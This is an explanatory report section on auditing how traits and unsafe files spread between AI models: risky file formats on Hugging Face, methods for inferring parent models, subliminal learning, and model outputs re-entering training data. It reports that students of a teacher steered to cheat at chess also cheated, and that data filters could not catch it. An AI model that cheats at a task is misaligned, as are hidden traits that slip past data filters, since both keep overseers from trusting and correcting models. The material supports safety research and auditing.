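A model's file can also be dangerous, because some older formats can run hidden code on the computer that loads the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, mostly for risks of this general kind. Only 136 were recorded as having models derived from them. Of those 419 derived models, 43 were also flagged.

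One flagged model, a small text-sentiment classifier, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 82 apps hosted on Hugging Face, and developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format.

An app that loads the original file runs whatever code is in it, and replacing the file protects the app the next time it loads. A child model has its own file, so replacing the original doesn't change it. Saving the child in a safe format removes the hidden code but would leave any harmful behaviour in the weights. Fine-tuning could remove that behaviour, but the child's file could still be in a dangerous format.

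The 43 flagged children out of 419 don't give the probability that a child inherits either problem, because most of the classifier's 24 children had never been scanned, and a child in the same old format may contain no malicious code. The study shows how widely people reuse flawed models, which an auditor could use to locate the edges between models, but it did not test whether any behaviour passed along those edges.

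### Reconstructing missing parents

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent listed (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*), and the site doesn't verify the parents listed for the rest. The labels that exist seem fairly reliable. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their stated parents and could not confirm two of the labels. Written descriptions can fill some of the gaps. In a test in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a derived model's description mentioned its true base model 54.3% of the time.

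Public weights are much better evidence. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that a child model's weights still closely match its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir compare small samples of the weights, and their tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in a test with eight candidate parents. It can also recover the recipe of a merge, because if a model's weights are a weighted average of its parents' weights, its sample is the same weighted average of their samples. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. The shares don't measure how much of a parent's behaviour survives, and some recipes subtract a model, which could make a behaviour less common.

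Similarity alone can't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, so a parent and two of its children can be pictured as three corners of a square, with the children at the corners next to the parent. The angle between the other two models is 90 degrees measured from the parent but only 45 degrees measured from either child, so the model with the wider angle is probably the parent. This rule gave the right direction for 95.3% of parent-child decisions in a test on 176 models.

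Many models are available only through an online service that hides the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which models were fine-tuned from which, using only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of its training examples, and models fine-tuned from the result (its children) mostly keep that increase. Suppose B is a base model fine-tuned on maths, and C is B fine-tuned on translation. C improves on the base model at both tasks, but improves on B only at translation. A child should improve on its parent at exactly one task, so B is a better candidate for C's parent than the base model is. The main method scores every possible pair in this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

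This method was tested on 25 small trees built for the purpose. It identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples, and 56% of the time when it had only similar ones. A simpler variant scored 84% and 50%, and always choosing the base model would have scored 32%. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers supplied the base model and the list of tasks, left out merges and made sure that no model was missing.

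Such errors can change a ranking considerably. If a method attached all 12 grandchildren in the earlier example directly to the base, the base's expected spread would rise from 7.12 to 10 and each child's would fall from 3.4 to 1, so an auditor would overlook the children.

Methods that compare weights can't detect that one model learned from another's outputs, because the student's weights needn't resemble the teacher's. The graph's edges between such models therefore have to come from training records.

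### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on the numbers alone, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often. The preference passed between models with the same base model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

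A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let the student start from weights θ, let the teacher have weights θ + d, and let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how the outputs on number prompts change with the weights. If d is small, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The product of this step with d is

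dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. So learning to write numbers like the teacher can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, and it usually moves them closer, including in ways that have nothing to do with numbers. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait comes along. A student with another base has different slopes, and the argument no longer applies.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the result from preferences to abilities and misconduct. They trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In a similar experiment, the accuracy of a student from another model family stayed at the level of a control, although that student could learn to count letters from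 direct examples.

Researchers altered a teacher model's internal state so that it cheated at a chess game it couldn't win honestly. Student models trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that hadn't been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. A filter that looks for cheating in the training data would remove nothing.

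The 58.3% is how often an affected student cheats, so it can't be used as the cascade model's transmission probability, which is the chance that a student becomes affected. If a model counts as active once it cheats in 30% of games, all three students became active, but a sample that small is compatible with a true probability as low as 37%. The students were also trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number. These contain far more information than the numbers themselves, and ordinary web text doesn't include them.

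### A probability for each pair of models

The same teacher model can affect two student models very differently. In an experiment reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student with the same Qwen base named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another family, OLMo, in either direction.

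In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the factors that two models with the same base share, using families of small models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table covers students trained on number sequences. A run counts as a success if the student's preference for the animal was stronger than in every control.

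| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a base model, but transfer through numbers is usually far weaker when they don't. The advantage of a shared base may depend on the training method. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base when the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

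How strongly a model passes on a preference is also separate from how easily it picks one up. With this second method, a model with 160 million weights passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. When the teacher and student were saved stages of a single model's training, multiplying a factor for the teacher by a factor for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

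Besides those two factors, spread depends on how close the teacher and student models are, so no single ranking of teachers holds for all students. Suppose a Qwen teacher and a Llama teacher have the same trait, and each passes it on with probability 0.7 to students with its own base and 0.03 to others. If nine Qwen students and one Llama student learn from both, the Qwen teacher has an expected spread of 1 + 9 × 0.7 + 0.03 = 7.33 and the Llama teacher 1 + 0.7 + 9 × 0.03 = 1.97. With nine Llama students and one Qwen student, the values swap. The independent cascade model can represent this because it gives every edge its own probability, but an auditor can't test each teacher once and use the result for all its students.

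The pairing of teacher and student doesn't fully determine what the student inherits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) kept a misaligned teacher fixed and changed only the harmless data it used to train a student. The data determined how much of the misbehaviour came through, but the kinds of request on which the student misbehaved most depended on the teacher.

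A trait may also change as it passes from one model to another. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. An auditor looking for other models that hate cats would have missed most of these students. However, Amjith and colleagues could identify the topic for nearly every student from the change in its weights, without seeing the training data, so an auditor with access to the weights before and after training could also check that way.

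### When outputs become later training data

Models write text that people publish, and developers then collect that text to train new models. A graph with one node for "the model" and one for "the web" therefore contains a loop, and it can't show whether a page appeared before or after a developer collected the training data. The auditor can remove the loop by giving each version of a model and each batch of published text its own dated node, and drawing an edge into a model only from text that existed when its developer collected the data. Greedy selection keeps its guarantee on this graph if the attempts are independent.

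Take three successive models, and suppose that text from any earlier model with a trait passes it on to a later one with probability 0.3. If the first model has the trait, the second acquires it with probability 0.3. The third can acquire it from the first model's old pages or from the second model's newer ones, so its probability is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.363.

The same method gives a fourth model a 43% probability of having the trait. The trait becomes more likely with each generation because the old pages stay online. In the dated graph, deleting the first model's pages after the second model's training, but before anyone collects data for the third, lowers the third model's probability from 36% to 9%. Deleting them before the second model's training would prevent the spread.

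Real probabilities would depend heavily on the trait. A false claim stated on a web page can affect a model built on any base. A trait hidden in number sequences needs a great deal of text from one teacher, and usually a closely related student, to spread. A general collection of web pages mixes text from many models and people. The loop is therefore more likely to carry what is stated openly in the text.

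To draw the dated graph, an auditor would need several records.

| Record | What it establishes |
| --- | --- |
| For each document, the model version that wrote it and the date | where an edge starts |
| For each training set, its documents and the date of collection | which edges are possible |
| For each model, its parents, release date and any merge recipe | which weights it inherited |
| For each student, its teachers and whether it learned from text or probabilities | how strong an edge might be |

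Public records lack much of the information needed to trace how models inherit behaviour from each other. Hugging Face lists March 2, 2022 as the upload date for every model uploaded before then, so the order of the older models is lost. Documentation also gets shorter from parent to child, so the models furthest down the tree have the least. People who publish text written by a model often don't say which model wrote it, and may not say that a model wrote it at all.

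A company that trains new models on its own models' outputs can keep all four records. It knows the teachers and the dates. Its models also often share a base, and hidden traits pass most easily through text between models that do. OpenAI could trace its models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward signal and to fine-tuning data because it had access to both. An outside auditor would have seen only that successive models mentioned goblins.
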